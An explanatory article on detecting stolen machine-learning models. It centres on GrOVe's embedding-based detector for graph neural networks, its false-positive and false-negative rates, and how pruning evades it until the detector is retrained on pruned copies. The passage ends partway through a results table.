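# Training model-theft detectors on modified copies: robustness to evasion and the cost in false positives

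## What a model-theft detector decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

A model-theft detector decides whether one machine-learning model was copied from another. It sends the same inputs to the owner's original, called the victim model, and to a model that someone else has deployed, called the suspect model, then compares their answers. It labels the suspect either a copy, meaning that someone derived it from the victim, or independent, meaning that its developer trained it without using the victim. The detector can be wrong by missing a copy, which leaves the owner without a remedy, or by labeling an independent model a copy, which falsely accuses its developer.

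### How models get copied

A neural network consists of an architecture, which is the plan of its layers, and weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Producing good weights takes a great deal of data, computing time and expert labour, and the simplest way to steal them is to take the file that stores them. When a company ships a model inside a phone, the customer already has that file. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,137 model artifacts from Apple devices and system images and found the learned parameters of 368 of them in unencrypted form. Encryption is a weak barrier. Earlier measurements on mobile apps, cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), found that 41% of apps with machine-learning models left them unprotected, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the protected apps. Models kept on servers are also at risk. Claims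 Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that intruders at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, had accessed the "incomplete models" of some customers.

A copier who cannot access the victim's model file can still copy its behaviour through model extraction. The copier sends inputs to the victim's public interface, records the answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. This requires no knowledge of the victim's weights, architecture or training data, and the copy's weights need not resemble the victim's. Researchers measure how closely the copy's behaviour matches by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer. They also report accuracy, the share on which the copy is right. Fidelity and accuracy can differ because a faithful copy also reproduces the victim's mistakes.

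Extraction of large language models is usually called distillation, and it happens on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on such campaigns. Both documents also describe distillation as a legitimate technique that laboratories routinely apply to their own models. So a detector can at best establish that one model derives from another. Determining whether the owner permitted it requires checking licences and terms of service.

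Prevention can reduce model theft but not eliminate it. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic estimated from early evidence that its new defences reduce harvested data by around 90 to 99%. For a campaign of 16 million exchanges, that would still leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already concluded in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* that, because owners cannot reliably prevent theft, they need a way to identify a stolen model afterwards and support the claim with evidence. The prospect of such evidence may also deter some copiers.

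A thief can modify a copied model in several ways. Pruning sets a fraction of the model's weights to zero, commonly the smallest ones. Fine-tuning continues its training on further data. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so a thief can use it to make the first copy and then again to turn that copy into the model they sell. A thief may do any of this for ordinary engineering reasons, such as making the model smaller or adapting it to a new task, so a detector that works only on unmodified copies will fail even against a thief who is not trying to hide.

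### Watermarks and fingerprints

An owner can plant evidence in a model in advance, in the form of a watermark. Typically, the owner trains the model to give odd, prearranged answers to a few secret trigger inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The owner can also watermark a model by adding a term to the training objective that pushes selected weights to encode a string of bits, but reading this kind of watermark requires access to the suspect model's weights.

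A fingerprint is a property the model already has. Many fingerprints use inputs close to the decision boundary, where a classifier's output changes from one class to another. Models trained separately tend to have slightly different boundaries, whereas a copy tends to keep the victim's.

Watermarking means altering the model or its training, which sometimes reduces accuracy, and the owner has to do it before release. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that nobody can add a watermark to a model that has already leaked. Fingerprinting has neither drawback, but it gives the owner less control over the risk of false accusations. The owner has to find out by experiment how much independent models differ, whereas a watermark can be chosen so that other models are unlikely to carry it.

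The terminology has become inconsistent in work on language models. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) calls planted marks "invasive fingerprinting" and existing traits "intrinsic fingerprinting", and the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) also puts both under one heading. A claim about "fingerprints" in this literature can therefore refer to either.

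Much of the evidence on detectors comes from graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as scientific papers linked by citations or products linked because customers buy them together. Each node starts with a vector of features, such as a paper's keywords. Each layer of the network updates a node's vector by averaging or otherwise combining its neighbours' vectors and merging the result with its own. After two layers, a paper's vector reflects the papers it is linked to and the papers linked to those. The final vector is the node's embedding, which a simple classifier can use to predict, for instance, the paper's field. Separately trained networks produce different embeddings for the same node, but an extraction attack on a service that returns embeddings trains the copy to match the victim's embeddings directly, which leaves a resemblance that a detector can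 look for.

A watermark that verifies reliably on a protected model can fail on a stolen copy. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve extraction attacks against twelve defences on ten public graphs. With medium query budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the graphs, and most attacks took minutes to run. The benchmark also tested ownership verification on both the protected models and the copies. On one graph of computer products, all four watermarks verified at 100% on the protected model, but at 59.2%, 14.7%, 10.0% and 0% on the extracted copies. For the watermark that fell to 0%, the median copy still agreed with the protected model on 84.3% of inputs.

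Extraction can remove a watermark because it teaches the copy how the victim behaves on the inputs that the copier sent. The watermark appears on secret inputs that the copier never sent, and two models can agree on ordinary inputs but differ on the secret ones. More queries or richer answers did not consistently restore the watermarks. On another graph, the watermark that survived best of the four stayed below 6% in all nine settings that Zhao and colleagues tried.

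This counts against watermarks specifically as a defense against extraction. A thief who takes the weights also takes the watermark, at least until the first modification. Fingerprints are not necessarily better. In the same experiment, the copies matched one query-based fingerprint on only 48% of its checks on average. Its perfect score on the victim means little because the method is comparing the victim with itself, so any claim for a detector has to rest on tests with actual copies.

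### A dispute, step by step

A detector needs a procedure around it, since an owner who runs the test alone could choose the inputs and the threshold to suit the accusation. Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (2024), in *GROVE*, whose detector compares node embeddings, describe one with a trusted third party, the verifier:

1. Before deployment, every developer registers the model. The developer computes a cryptographic commitment, for example a hash (a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed the model), and obtains a secure timestamp for it.
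2. An owner who suspects theft gives the verifier the victim's commitment and timestamp and names the developer of the suspect model. The verifier asks that developer for the same two items.
3. The verifier checks that both models match their commitments and that the victim has the earlier timestamp. If it does not, the claim fails here. The verifier also checks that both models consist of standard layers.
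4. The verifier draws a set of inputs from the same distribution as the victim's training data and sends them to both models.
5. The detector compares the two sets of outputs and labels the suspect a copy or independent.

In the simplest version, both developers give their models to the verifier. Where confidentiality rules that out, cryptographic protocols or secure hardware could replace the handover, though Waheed and colleagues leave the details open. The verifier must also check that the accused developer submitted the model it actually deploys, which it can do by comparing the submitted model's answers with the deployed model's. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) requires less of the accused developer, because the verifier needs only query access to the suspect model.

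The timestamps stop an accuser whose model is newer, but an early registrant can still attempt a deliberate false accusation. A bigger problem is that the scheme depends on developers registering their models, including developers with something to hide. Courts are also not obliged to accept the outcome. Shao and colleagues note that no mature legal provisions exist yet for such a verifier, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists the legal side of extraction among the field's underexplored problems.

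### Owning a model and owning its data

The same model can count as independent or as a copy, depending on whether the dispute is about the victim model or its training data. Suppose a second developer trains a model from scratch on the victim's training data, using the same architecture and never querying the victim. If the dispute is about the victim model, the new model is independent, because nothing in it comes from the victim's weights or answers. But if the dispute is about data that the owner collected privately, the new model derives from the owner's property, and a correct detector should flag it.

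The two claims need different measurements. For the claim about data, Waheed and colleagues describe dataset inference, a method by Maini and others. Training tends to push a model's training examples away from its decision boundary, so if the owner's private examples lie unusually far from the suspect's boundary, the suspect probably trained on them. Embeddings, by contrast, seem to differ between models even when the training data is the same. Waheed and colleagues trained 54 pairs of graph networks, each pair on the same data, and a two-dimensional plot separated the two models' embeddings in every case, even when the architectures matched. Embeddings are therefore poor evidence of shared data, but they are promising for testing whether a model was copied.

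Confusing the two claims would lead to false accusations, because many developers train on the same public datasets and a detector that reacts to shared data would flag all their models as copies of one another. The hardest fair test of a model-ownership detector therefore uses independent models trained on the victim's data with the victim's architecture. Low error rates on models trained on other data are much weaker evidence that the detector is reliable.

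### Counting the errors

Most detectors first compute a score and then compare it with a decision threshold. For one common family of fingerprints, Shao and colleagues write the rule as an average distance. With victim V, suspect S, test inputs x₁ to xₙ, a function f that turns a model's answer into the fingerprint, and a distance d, the suspect counts as a copy if

(1/n) · Σ d( f(V(xᵢ)), f(S(xᵢ)) ) ≤ τ

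where τ is the threshold. Other detectors output a similarity score, and then a suspect counts as a copy if it scores above the threshold. Take an invented test of such a detector on 100 copies and 100 independent models:

| Threshold | Copies caught | Copies missed | Independent models accused | Independent models cleared | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 2% | 20% |
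| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 5 | 95 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 1 | 99 | 25% | 1% |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of copies that the detector labels independent. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of independent models that it labels copies. The two rates have different denominators, and neither is the number of accusations, so the FPR alone is not enough to work out how many accusations are false. If a verifier screened 1,000 models, of which 10 were copies, a detector with the error rates in the middle row would make about 9 correct accusations and about 50 wrong ones. When an owner has other grounds for suspecting a model, the odds that it is a copy are much higher before the detector is run.

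The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of copies caught against the FPR as the threshold varies. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using straight lines to join the table's three points and the two endpoints, where the detector accuses nobody or everybody, gives an AUC of about 0.97. The AUC summarizes all thresholds, so this high value is the same whether the verifier uses the row with an FPR of 1% or the row with an FPR of 20%. It is useful for comparing detectors, but a developer facing an accusation needs the FPR at the threshold the verifier will use.

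Both error rates are imprecise when measured on a few models. A detector that flags none of 20 independent models has a measured FPR of zero, but a detector with a true FPR of 14% would still flag none of them about one time in twenty.

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, as the table shows. Training the detector on modified copies changes the scores, and therefore the shape of the trade-off curve between the two errors. This can lower both error rates at once, but it can also make the detector's criteria for a copy so broad that it starts to flag independent models.

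## A detector trained on the outputs of copies and independent models

GrOVe, which Waheed and colleagues introduced in 2023, detects copied graph neural networks using a classifier trained on examples of copies and independent models. In the basic version, all the example copies are unmodified, so its error rates are the baseline for judging the effect of adding modified copies to the training data.

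### Why a threshold on distance failed

GrOVe targets an extraction attack that Shen and others published in 2022. The copier sends the victim model a graph, receives an embedding for every node, and trains a two-part copy. The first part is a graph network trained to match the victim's embeddings as closely as possible, and the second is a small classifier trained to predict the nodes' true labels from those embeddings. In the Type 1 attack, the copier knows the graph's edges. In Type 2, it knows only the nodes' features and labels, so it has to estimate the edges, starting by linking nodes with similar features.

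Because the attack pulls the copy's embeddings toward the victim's, the obvious test is to measure the distance between them. Waheed and colleagues compared 108 combinations of a victim, a copy and an independent model. The distances from the victim overlapped heavily for copies and independent models, and a threshold produced high error rates. In two-dimensional plots, the copy's embeddings had overlapped with the victim's while the independent model's stood apart, but the plots were made with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together without preserving distances.

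The distance they used was the Euclidean one. For a node that the victim embeds as v and the suspect as s, it is

√( Σ (vₖ − sₖ)² )

where k runs over the coordinates. This adds up the squared differences and gives every coordinate the same weight. A copy that reproduces most coordinates well and a few badly can therefore end up as far from the victim as an independent model that is moderately wrong everywhere. GrOVe keeps the squared differences separate, so that a classifier can learn how much each one matters.

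### How GrOVe learns and decides

The verifier builds a new detector for each victim:

1. It makes copies of the victim by running the extraction attack, and trains independent models from scratch on the victim's training data.
2. It feeds a verification graph to the victim and to all of these models, and records each model's embedding of every node.
3. For each node and each model, it subtracts the model's embedding from the victim's, coordinate by coordinate, and squares the results. With embeddings of 256 numbers, this gives a vector of 256 squared differences.
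4. It labels the vectors from copies "similar" and the vectors from independent models "not similar".
5. It trains a two-layer perceptron, a small neural network of fully connected layers, to predict the label from the vector. Waheed and colleagues tried layers of 64 and 128 units and two activation functions, and kept the combination that did best in cross-validation.

The verifier has to do this only when a dispute arises. Training generally took Waheed and colleagues less than three hours per victim.

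To judge a suspect, the verifier runs the verification graph through the victim V and the suspect S and computes the squared differences for each of the n nodes. The perceptron C outputs 1 for a node it classifies as similar and 0 otherwise. The suspect counts as a copy if

(1/n) · Σ C( (V(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ))² ) > 0.5

The detector labels a suspect model a copy if it classifies a majority of nodes as similar. Waheed and colleagues found that it classifies about 90% of nodes as similar for a copy and about 10% for an independent model.

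Comparing embeddings coordinate by coordinate makes sense only because the attack aligns the coordinates. It trains the 17th number in the copy's embedding, for example, to match the 17th number in the victim's. In an independent model, the 17th number need not correspond to the victim's, since two training runs can store the same information in different places. The subtraction also requires embeddings of equal length, so GrOVe applies only when the victim and the suspect have the same embedding dimension, as Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026) point out in *COPYCOP*. Waheed and colleagues gave all their models the same layer size, so this limit did not affect their experiments.

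### A worked example

Take an invented victim whose embeddings have three numbers instead of 256. It embeds one node as (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). A copy and an independent model embed the same node as follows:

| Model | Embedding | Squared differences from the victim | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | (0.7, 0.3, 1.0) | (0.01, 0.00, 0.25) | 0.51 |
| Independent model | (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.16, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.51 |

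The squared differences add up to 0.26 in both rows, so no distance threshold can separate the two models on this node. But if the other training nodes show the same pattern, with copies close to the victim on the first two coordinates and farther from it on the third, the perceptron can learn to ignore the third. For example, it could classify a node as similar if the first two squared differences add up to less than 0.1. That sum is 0.01 for the copy and 0.25 for the independent model.

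Now the verifier applies the rule to a suspect on five nodes:

| Node | Victim | Suspect | Squared differences | Sum of first two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3, 0.9) | (0.01, 0.00, 0.16) | 0.01 | similar |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.09) | 0.02 | similar |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.7) | (0.00, 0.04, 0.00) | 0.04 | similar |
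| 4 | (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) | (0.16, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.17 | not similar |
| 5 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.5) | (0.04, 0.01, 0.04) | 0.05 | similar |

Four of the five nodes (80%) are similar, so the detector classifies the suspect as a copy. Nodes 1 and 4 get different labels even though they are almost equally far from the victim's embeddings, at 0.41 and 0.42. A real perceptron can learn more complicated rules, such as one in which a large difference in one coordinate matters only if the difference in another is also large.

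### The experiment

Waheed and colleagues tested GrOVe on six public graphs. Four connect research papers (ACM, CiteSeer, DBLP and PubMed), CoAuthor connects researchers who have written together, and Amazon connects products that customers buy together. The models used three architectures that differ mainly in how a node combines its neighbours' vectors. GraphSAGE averages them, GAT weights them by learned importance, and GIN sums them and passes the result through a small network.

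The data splits were meant to make verification hard. In each graph, 40% of the nodes were used to train the victim and the independent models, and a separate 40% went to the copier. Another 10% was used to measure accuracy, and the last 10% formed the verification graph. Because the independent models shared the victim's training data and the copies did not, a detector that reacted to shared data instead of copying would have flagged the independent models and missed the copies.

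The training examples for each victim came from three independent models and two copies. Both copies came from the Type 1 attack, so testing on Type 2 copies also showed whether GrOVe could recognize a slightly different theft. Waheed and colleagues then trained nine more versions of each of the five models from new random starting weights, which gave 27 independent models and 18 copies to test per victim. They ran each experiment five times.

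| Graph | Nodes in the verification graph | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy of Type 1 copies | Fidelity of Type 1 copies | GrOVe's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 303 | 90.6% | 88.8% | 93.1% | 2.2% |
| Amazon | 765 | 87.9% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 3.4% |
| CiteSeer | 412 | 80.4% | 75.7% | 90.7% | 0% |
| CoAuthor | 3,449 | 92.6% | 91.9% | 94.9% | 0% |
| DBLP | 1,772 | 69.6% | 67.4% | 83.3% | 0% |
| PubMed | 1,972 | 84.6% | 82.9% | 92.3% | 0.2% |

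GrOVe caught every copy of both types on all six graphs, for an FNR of zero, and rarely accused independent models. Each graph had 405 verdicts on independent models (27 test models for each of three victims, over five runs), so the FPRs correspond to about 14 false accusations on Amazon, nine on ACM and one on PubMed. The 95% confidence intervals are wide relative to the rates (3.4% ± 2.9 points on Amazon and 2.2% ± 2.2 on ACM), and a measured rate of zero on so few models does not rule out a small true rate.

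These copies also had high fidelity, agreeing with the victim on 83% to 95% of nodes. Waheed and colleagues acknowledge that GrOVe could miss copies from an attack that aims for lower fidelity, though they knew of no such attack on graph networks at the time.

### Later tests of the zero miss rate

For their 2026 benchmark, Zhao and colleagues ran GrOVe's released code on extracted copies. It detected 74.0% of the copies and wrongly flagged 0.4% of independent models. It may have missed the other copies because attackers in this benchmark receive labels or confidence scores, and a copy trained on those can match the victim's answers while having quite different embeddings.

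Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-box Ownership Verification for Graph Neural Networks*, had already shown how much the detector depends on embeddings. They kept the original design but gave the detector class probabilities instead, which is what many services return. It then missed every copy on Amazon, DBLP and PubMed and 78% of copies on CiteSeer, although it still caught them all on Cora, a smaller citation graph. Its FPR was zero throughout, but this means little on the datasets where it classified almost every model as independent. If a service returns only labels, Waheed and colleagues would have the verifier read the embeddings from inside the model, which requires the owner's cooperation.

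So the FNR of zero holds for one family of attacks and for verifiers who can obtain embeddings. GrOVe's general miss rate may be higher, even for unmodified copies.

### What sets the false-positive rate

The perceptron learns from the independent examples how similar to the victim a model can be without being a copy. GrOVe's examples share the victim's training data, which should keep the FPR low for developers who used the same public dataset. But the independent models in the test differed from the examples only in their random starting weights. They had the same training data and the same three architectures, so the test gives little evidence of the FPR for independent models with other architectures.

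Zhou and colleagues tested this with the original embedding-based detector. They first replicated the favourable conditions of GrOVe's evaluation, in which the copies used to train the detector have the same architectures and number of layers as the thief's copies and are made with the same query data. They then relaxed these conditions. In the "new designs" columns below, the suspects, both copies and independent models, have three layers instead of two and use architectures absent from the detector's training.

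| Graph | Familiar designs, same query data | Familiar designs, different query data | New designs, same query data | New designs, different query data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 8.9% | 0% | 18.3% |
| CiteSeer | 8.9% | 18.9% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 31.7% | 38.3% |
| DBLP | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| PubMed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |

On Amazon, the new designs alone raised the FPR from zero to almost a third. A developer who independently trained a model on that graph could be accused of theft for adding a layer and picking a less common architecture. The FPR stayed near zero on PubMed and DBLP, so the problem depends heavily on the graph. Even between the original results and the replication, the FPR went from zero to 8.9% on CiteSeer and from 3.4% to zero on Amazon, so the FPR for a single graph is evidently not a stable property of the method.

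The second column is the most relevant to training on modified copies. Independent models are made without query data, so the only relevant change from the first column is in the detector's example copies. With that change, the FPR rose from 8.9% to 18.9% on CiteSeer and from zero to 8.9% on Cora. The standard deviations are large (10.2 points for the higher CiteSeer figure), so some of the increase may be chance. But an increase makes sense, because the perceptron draws its boundary between two groups of examples, and changing the copies can move that boundary so that an unchanged independent model is classified as a copy.

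Another influence on the FPR is the small number of models behind a large number of examples. On Amazon, three independent models and two copies produce 2,295 negative and 1,530 positive examples. Zhou and colleagues explain that this is why GrOVe can make do with so few models, since even one supplies enough data to train on. But all 765 nodes from one model carry that model's peculiarities. The standard formula for clustered samples gives an idea of the loss. If m examples from the same model have a correlation of ρ, then n examples are worth only

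n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones for estimating an average. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 2,295 negatives would be worth about 30. The perceptron may learn what is peculiar to three particular independent models instead of what independent models have in common. Cross-validation will not necessarily reveal this. If it splits the examples by node, each model contributes to both the training part and the test part, and the score reflects performance on models that the perceptron already knows.

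The vote makes the problem worse. If each node of an independent model had a separate 10% chance of looking similar to the victim's, a wrong majority on ACM's 303 nodes would be 23 standard deviations above the average, and false accusations would almost never happen. But GrOVe's FPR on ACM was 2.2%, so the false accusations must come from whole models that resemble the victim on most of their nodes. A larger verification graph would not remove them. Training on more independent models might, because the perceptron would then have examples closer to these unusual cases.

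Waheed and colleagues report that the exact vote threshold does not matter. This is true for typical models, where the share of similar nodes is 10% for independent models and 90% for copies, but not for the exceptions. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% would clear every independent model whose share lies between the two, but would also miss any copy in that range. Unmodified copies are far enough above 70% to allow the change, but pruning removes that margin by lowering a copy's share of similar nodes.

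Zhou and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't use a vote. It joins a model's class probabilities for all of the victim's training nodes into one vector and treats the whole model as a single example. The verifier therefore has to train many more models, and they tried between 30 and 150. They also recommend altering some features in the victim's training data to strengthen the fingerprint. Even without that step, and with different query data, the detector flagged no independent models as copies on CiteSeer, whether their designs were familiar or new. On Amazon, it still flagged 11.6% of independent models with new designs, compared with 38.3% for GrOVe.

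## Pruning defeats the basic detector, and training on pruned copies repairs it

GrOVe's perceptron classifies about 90% of an unmodified copy's nodes as similar to the victim's, and GrOVe labels a model a copy if more than half of its nodes are classified this way. To evade detection, a copier has to move the copy's embeddings far enough from the victim's to bring that share down to half or less, without making the copy useless. Waheed and colleagues tested four ways of doing this. GrOVe detected every copy in the first three tests, but it missed so many in the fourth, which used pruning, that the researchers retrained the perceptron with pruned copies among its examples.

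All four tests alter the copy itself. With less effort, a thief could hand the verifier a different model or transform the embeddings after the model has computed them. Waheed and colleagues rely on the verifier's checks against both.

### Three evasions that failed

Fine-tuning changes a copy's weights, but an earlier version of the GrOVe paper argued that this could not hide the copy. Fine-tuning on new labels would normally update only the copy's classifier and leave its embeddings unchanged. A copier can update both, but GrOVe's FNR was still zero when Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned copies end to end, which let the new labels change the embeddings too.

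In the second test, double extraction, the copier runs the extraction attack on the victim, runs it again on the resulting copy, and deploys the copy of the copy. Each round adds its own errors, so the final embeddings should lie farther from the victim's. The perceptron's examples included only first-generation copies, yet GrOVe caught all the second-generation ones, whether they came from Type 1 or Type 2 attacks. The figures for Type 1 are:

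| Graph | Accuracy, copied once | Accuracy, copied twice | Fidelity, copied once | Fidelity, copied twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 88.8% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| Amazon | 86.1% | 78.0% | 87.0% | 78.2% |
| CiteSeer | 75.7% | 68.1% | 90.7% | 71.9% |
| CoAuthor | 91.9% | 91.8% | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| DBLP | 67.4% | 68.6% | 83.3% | 78.6% |
| PubMed | 82.9% | 82.9% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

On CoAuthor, DBLP and PubMed, the second round of copying barely reduced accuracy, so these are the graphs where it would have been worth trying, but it did not help the copies evade detection. On CiteSeer, the second-generation copies disagreed with the victim on 28% of nodes, and GrOVe still recognized them. This is probably because the first round matches each of the first copy's coordinates to the victim's, and the second round matches the second copy's to the first's, so the coordinates can stay aligned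 even while the predictions drift.

The third test tried to change the overall distribution of the embeddings. Waheed and colleagues trained the copy alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the copy's embeddings from random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The training pushed the copy towards embeddings that the discriminator would classify as Gaussian draws. The FNR was again zero, but this is much weaker evidence than the other two results. The distribution did not shift as intended, so the experiment did not test GrOVe on a copy with shifted embeddings. Waheed and colleagues conjecture that high fidelity forces a copy's distribution to resemble the victim's. That may be right, but they tried only one target distribution, and a copier could use any embeddings that the perceptron classifies as "not similar".

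### How zeroed weights flip votes

Each number in a layer's output starts as a weighted sum. With inputs m₁, m₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the layer computes

z = Σ wⱼmⱼ

and then replaces z with zero if it is negative. Suppose the copier sets each weight to zero with probability p. The pruned sum is then random, with

mean = (1 − p) · z

variance = p(1 − p) · Σ (wⱼmⱼ)²

Pruning therefore shrinks the sum towards zero on average and adds noise. The shrinkage compounds across layers, so pruning L layers at ratio p multiplies the embedding by roughly (1 − p)^L, ignoring the constants that layers also add. At p = 0.2, this factor is 0.64 for two layers and 0.51 for three. At p = 0.4, it is 0.36 for two layers and 0.22 for three.

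Shrinkage does little harm to the copy's predictions, because the copy predicts the class with the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class that is. But GrOVe's squared differences depend on the absolute size of the numbers, so a pruned copy can give nearly the same answers as before even though its embeddings have moved far from the victim's. Waheed and colleagues note only that pruning alters the distribution of the embeddings. Real pruning also adds noise, but shrinkage alone is enough to defeat a simple detector.

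The invented suspect from the earlier worked example shows this. The detector there classifies a node as similar if the first two squared differences add up to less than 0.1. Assume that the suspect has two layers and that pruning only shrinks its embeddings, to 81% of their original size at a ratio of 0.1 and to 64% at a ratio of 0.2:

| Node | Sum when unpruned | Sum at ratio 0.1 | Sum at ratio 0.2 |
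|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Similar nodes | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The detector still classifies the suspect as a copy at a pruning level of 0.1, but at 0.2 no vote identifies it as a copy, so it passes as independent. A larger verification graph would not prevent this, because every node passes through the same pruned weights and most of the nodes shift together.

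### The pruning test

Waheed and colleagues pruned copies at ratios from 0.1 to 0.7. They stopped there because heavier pruning reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on every graph. At each ratio they had 18 test copies per victim, nine versions of each of two architectures. They counted GrOVe as robust if it had a low FNR on copies that had lost less than five points of accuracy, which in practice meant copies pruned at ratios up to 0.4.

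GrOVe did not meet this standard. Its FNR began to rise at a pruning ratio of 0.2 on some graphs and 0.3 on others, and Waheed and colleagues describe it as failing at 0.3 to 0.4 on most graphs. A copier could therefore prune a third of the weights, keep a usable model and have a good chance of escaping detection. The exception was CoAuthor, where the FNR stayed low up to a ratio of 0.6. Waheed and colleagues do not explain why, but input size may be one reason. CoAuthor's nodes have 8,415 features each, against 500 to 1,870 on the other graphs, and the noise from pruning tends to average out in a longer sum. The shrinkage would remain, so input size can't be the whole explanation.

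The pruning ratio is a good measure of how much a copy has changed only if one also knows which weights the copier removed. In the slides for their 2024 talk, Waheed and colleagues describe removing weights at random. Engineers more often remove the smallest weights, which disturbs a model far less. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, a random 40% of them account for 40% of the total squared weight, but the smallest 40% account for only about 3.5%. When inputs are unrelated and similar in size, the expected squared change in a neuron's weighted sum is proportional to the total squared weight removed. A copier would therefore have to remove about the smallest 83% of the weights to disturb the model as much as removing a random 40% does. So the ratios at which GrOVe failed, and the range that its repair covers, are specific to random pruning.

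### The repair

The repair changes the perceptron's training examples but not the comparison or the vote. The verifier takes the example copies it has already extracted, prunes them at ratios up to 0.4 and feeds the verification graph to each pruned version. It labels all the resulting vectors of squared differences "similar", adds them to the existing examples and retrains the perceptron.

For each victim, Waheed and colleagues count two extracted copies, or ten versions once pruned variants are included. This fits five versions of each copy, one unpruned and the others pruned at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On Amazon, the number of "similar" examples would rise from 1,530 to 7,650. These still come from only two extractions, so the perceptron's training data would vary more in pruning but no more in how the copies were made.

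The retrained detector had an FNR of nearly zero on all six graphs up to a ratio of 0.4. It also still caught every unmodified copy and every copy of a copy. Because the test copies were new ones, trained from different random starting weights, these results are good evidence that the perceptron learned something general about randomly pruned copies rather than memorizing the eight in its training set. But the test used the same kind of pruning, over the same range of ratios, as the training. It did not include copies with their smallest weights removed, or copies with whole neurons removed, which would set some coordinates of the embedding to zero throughout.

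Waheed and colleagues also do not describe any fine-tuning after pruning, although engineers commonly use it to recover lost accuracy. With fine-tuning, a copier might prune beyond 0.4 and still have a good model. Fine-tuning on the victim's recorded embeddings moves the copy back towards the victim and makes it easier to detect, but fine-tuning on class labels alone does not pull the embeddings back in this way. GrOVe succeeded against fine-tuned copies, but those copies started out unpruned and close to the victim, so the result does not show whether it would detect copies that were pruned first. Researchers have tested later detectors against pruning and fine-tuning combined.

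### How this differs from adversarial training

On their poster, Waheed and colleagues call the repair "adversarial training". The term usually refers to a procedure in which the examples respond to the model in training. For a detector with parameters θ and a set A of alterations that a copier could make, it would look for the θ that minimizes

Σ max over a in A of loss(θ, a(copy))

where the sum runs over the example copies. At each step, the procedure searches for the alteration that the current detector handles worst, trains on it, and searches again. GrOVe's repair minimizes a simpler quantity, alongside the loss on the independent models:

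Σ Σ over r in {0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4} of loss(θ, copy pruned at ratio r)

The verifier prunes the copies once, before training, and never searches for pruned copies that the new perceptron misses. "Data augmentation" would be a more accurate name for this repair, and the talk slides describe it as augmenting the training data.

The difference matters because a copier can search. GrOVe's recipe is public, and a copier who has carried out the extraction attack already has a stock of the victim's embeddings. By making a few more copies and training a few independent models, the copier can build a private version of the detector. The copier can then prune the same copy in many random ways and deploy the version with the fewest similar nodes. Suppose that a single random pruning escapes 1% of the time. If the attempts were unrelated, the chance that at least one of 100 would escape is

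1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The real chance could be well below this, because prunings of the same copy are related and the private detector would differ somewhat from the verifier's. Still, an FNR of "nearly zero" on copies pruned once at random does not bound the FNR against someone who picks the best of many attempts. Waheed and colleagues did not test this kind of copier.

The verifier does have an advantage, because it trains the detector only after a dispute has begun, when the copier has already registered a particular model and cannot change it. A verifier who receives the model itself could count the zeros among its weights and prune the example copies to the same extent. GrOVe has no such step, but it would be easy to add.

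### False positives before and after

In the invented example, a detector that accepts all five nodes at a ratio of 0.2 needs a limit above 0.21 instead of 0.1. The independent model in the same example had a sum of 0.25, so it would now be only just outside. One might therefore expect the retrained GrOVe to accuse more independent models. Overall, it accused fewer:

| Graph | FPR before | FPR after | Approximate false accusations before | Approximate false accusations after |
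|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 2.2% ± 2.2 | 0% | 9 | 0 |
| Amazon | 3.4% ± 2.9 | 1.4% | 14 | 6 |
| CiteSeer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| CoAuthor | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| DBLP | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
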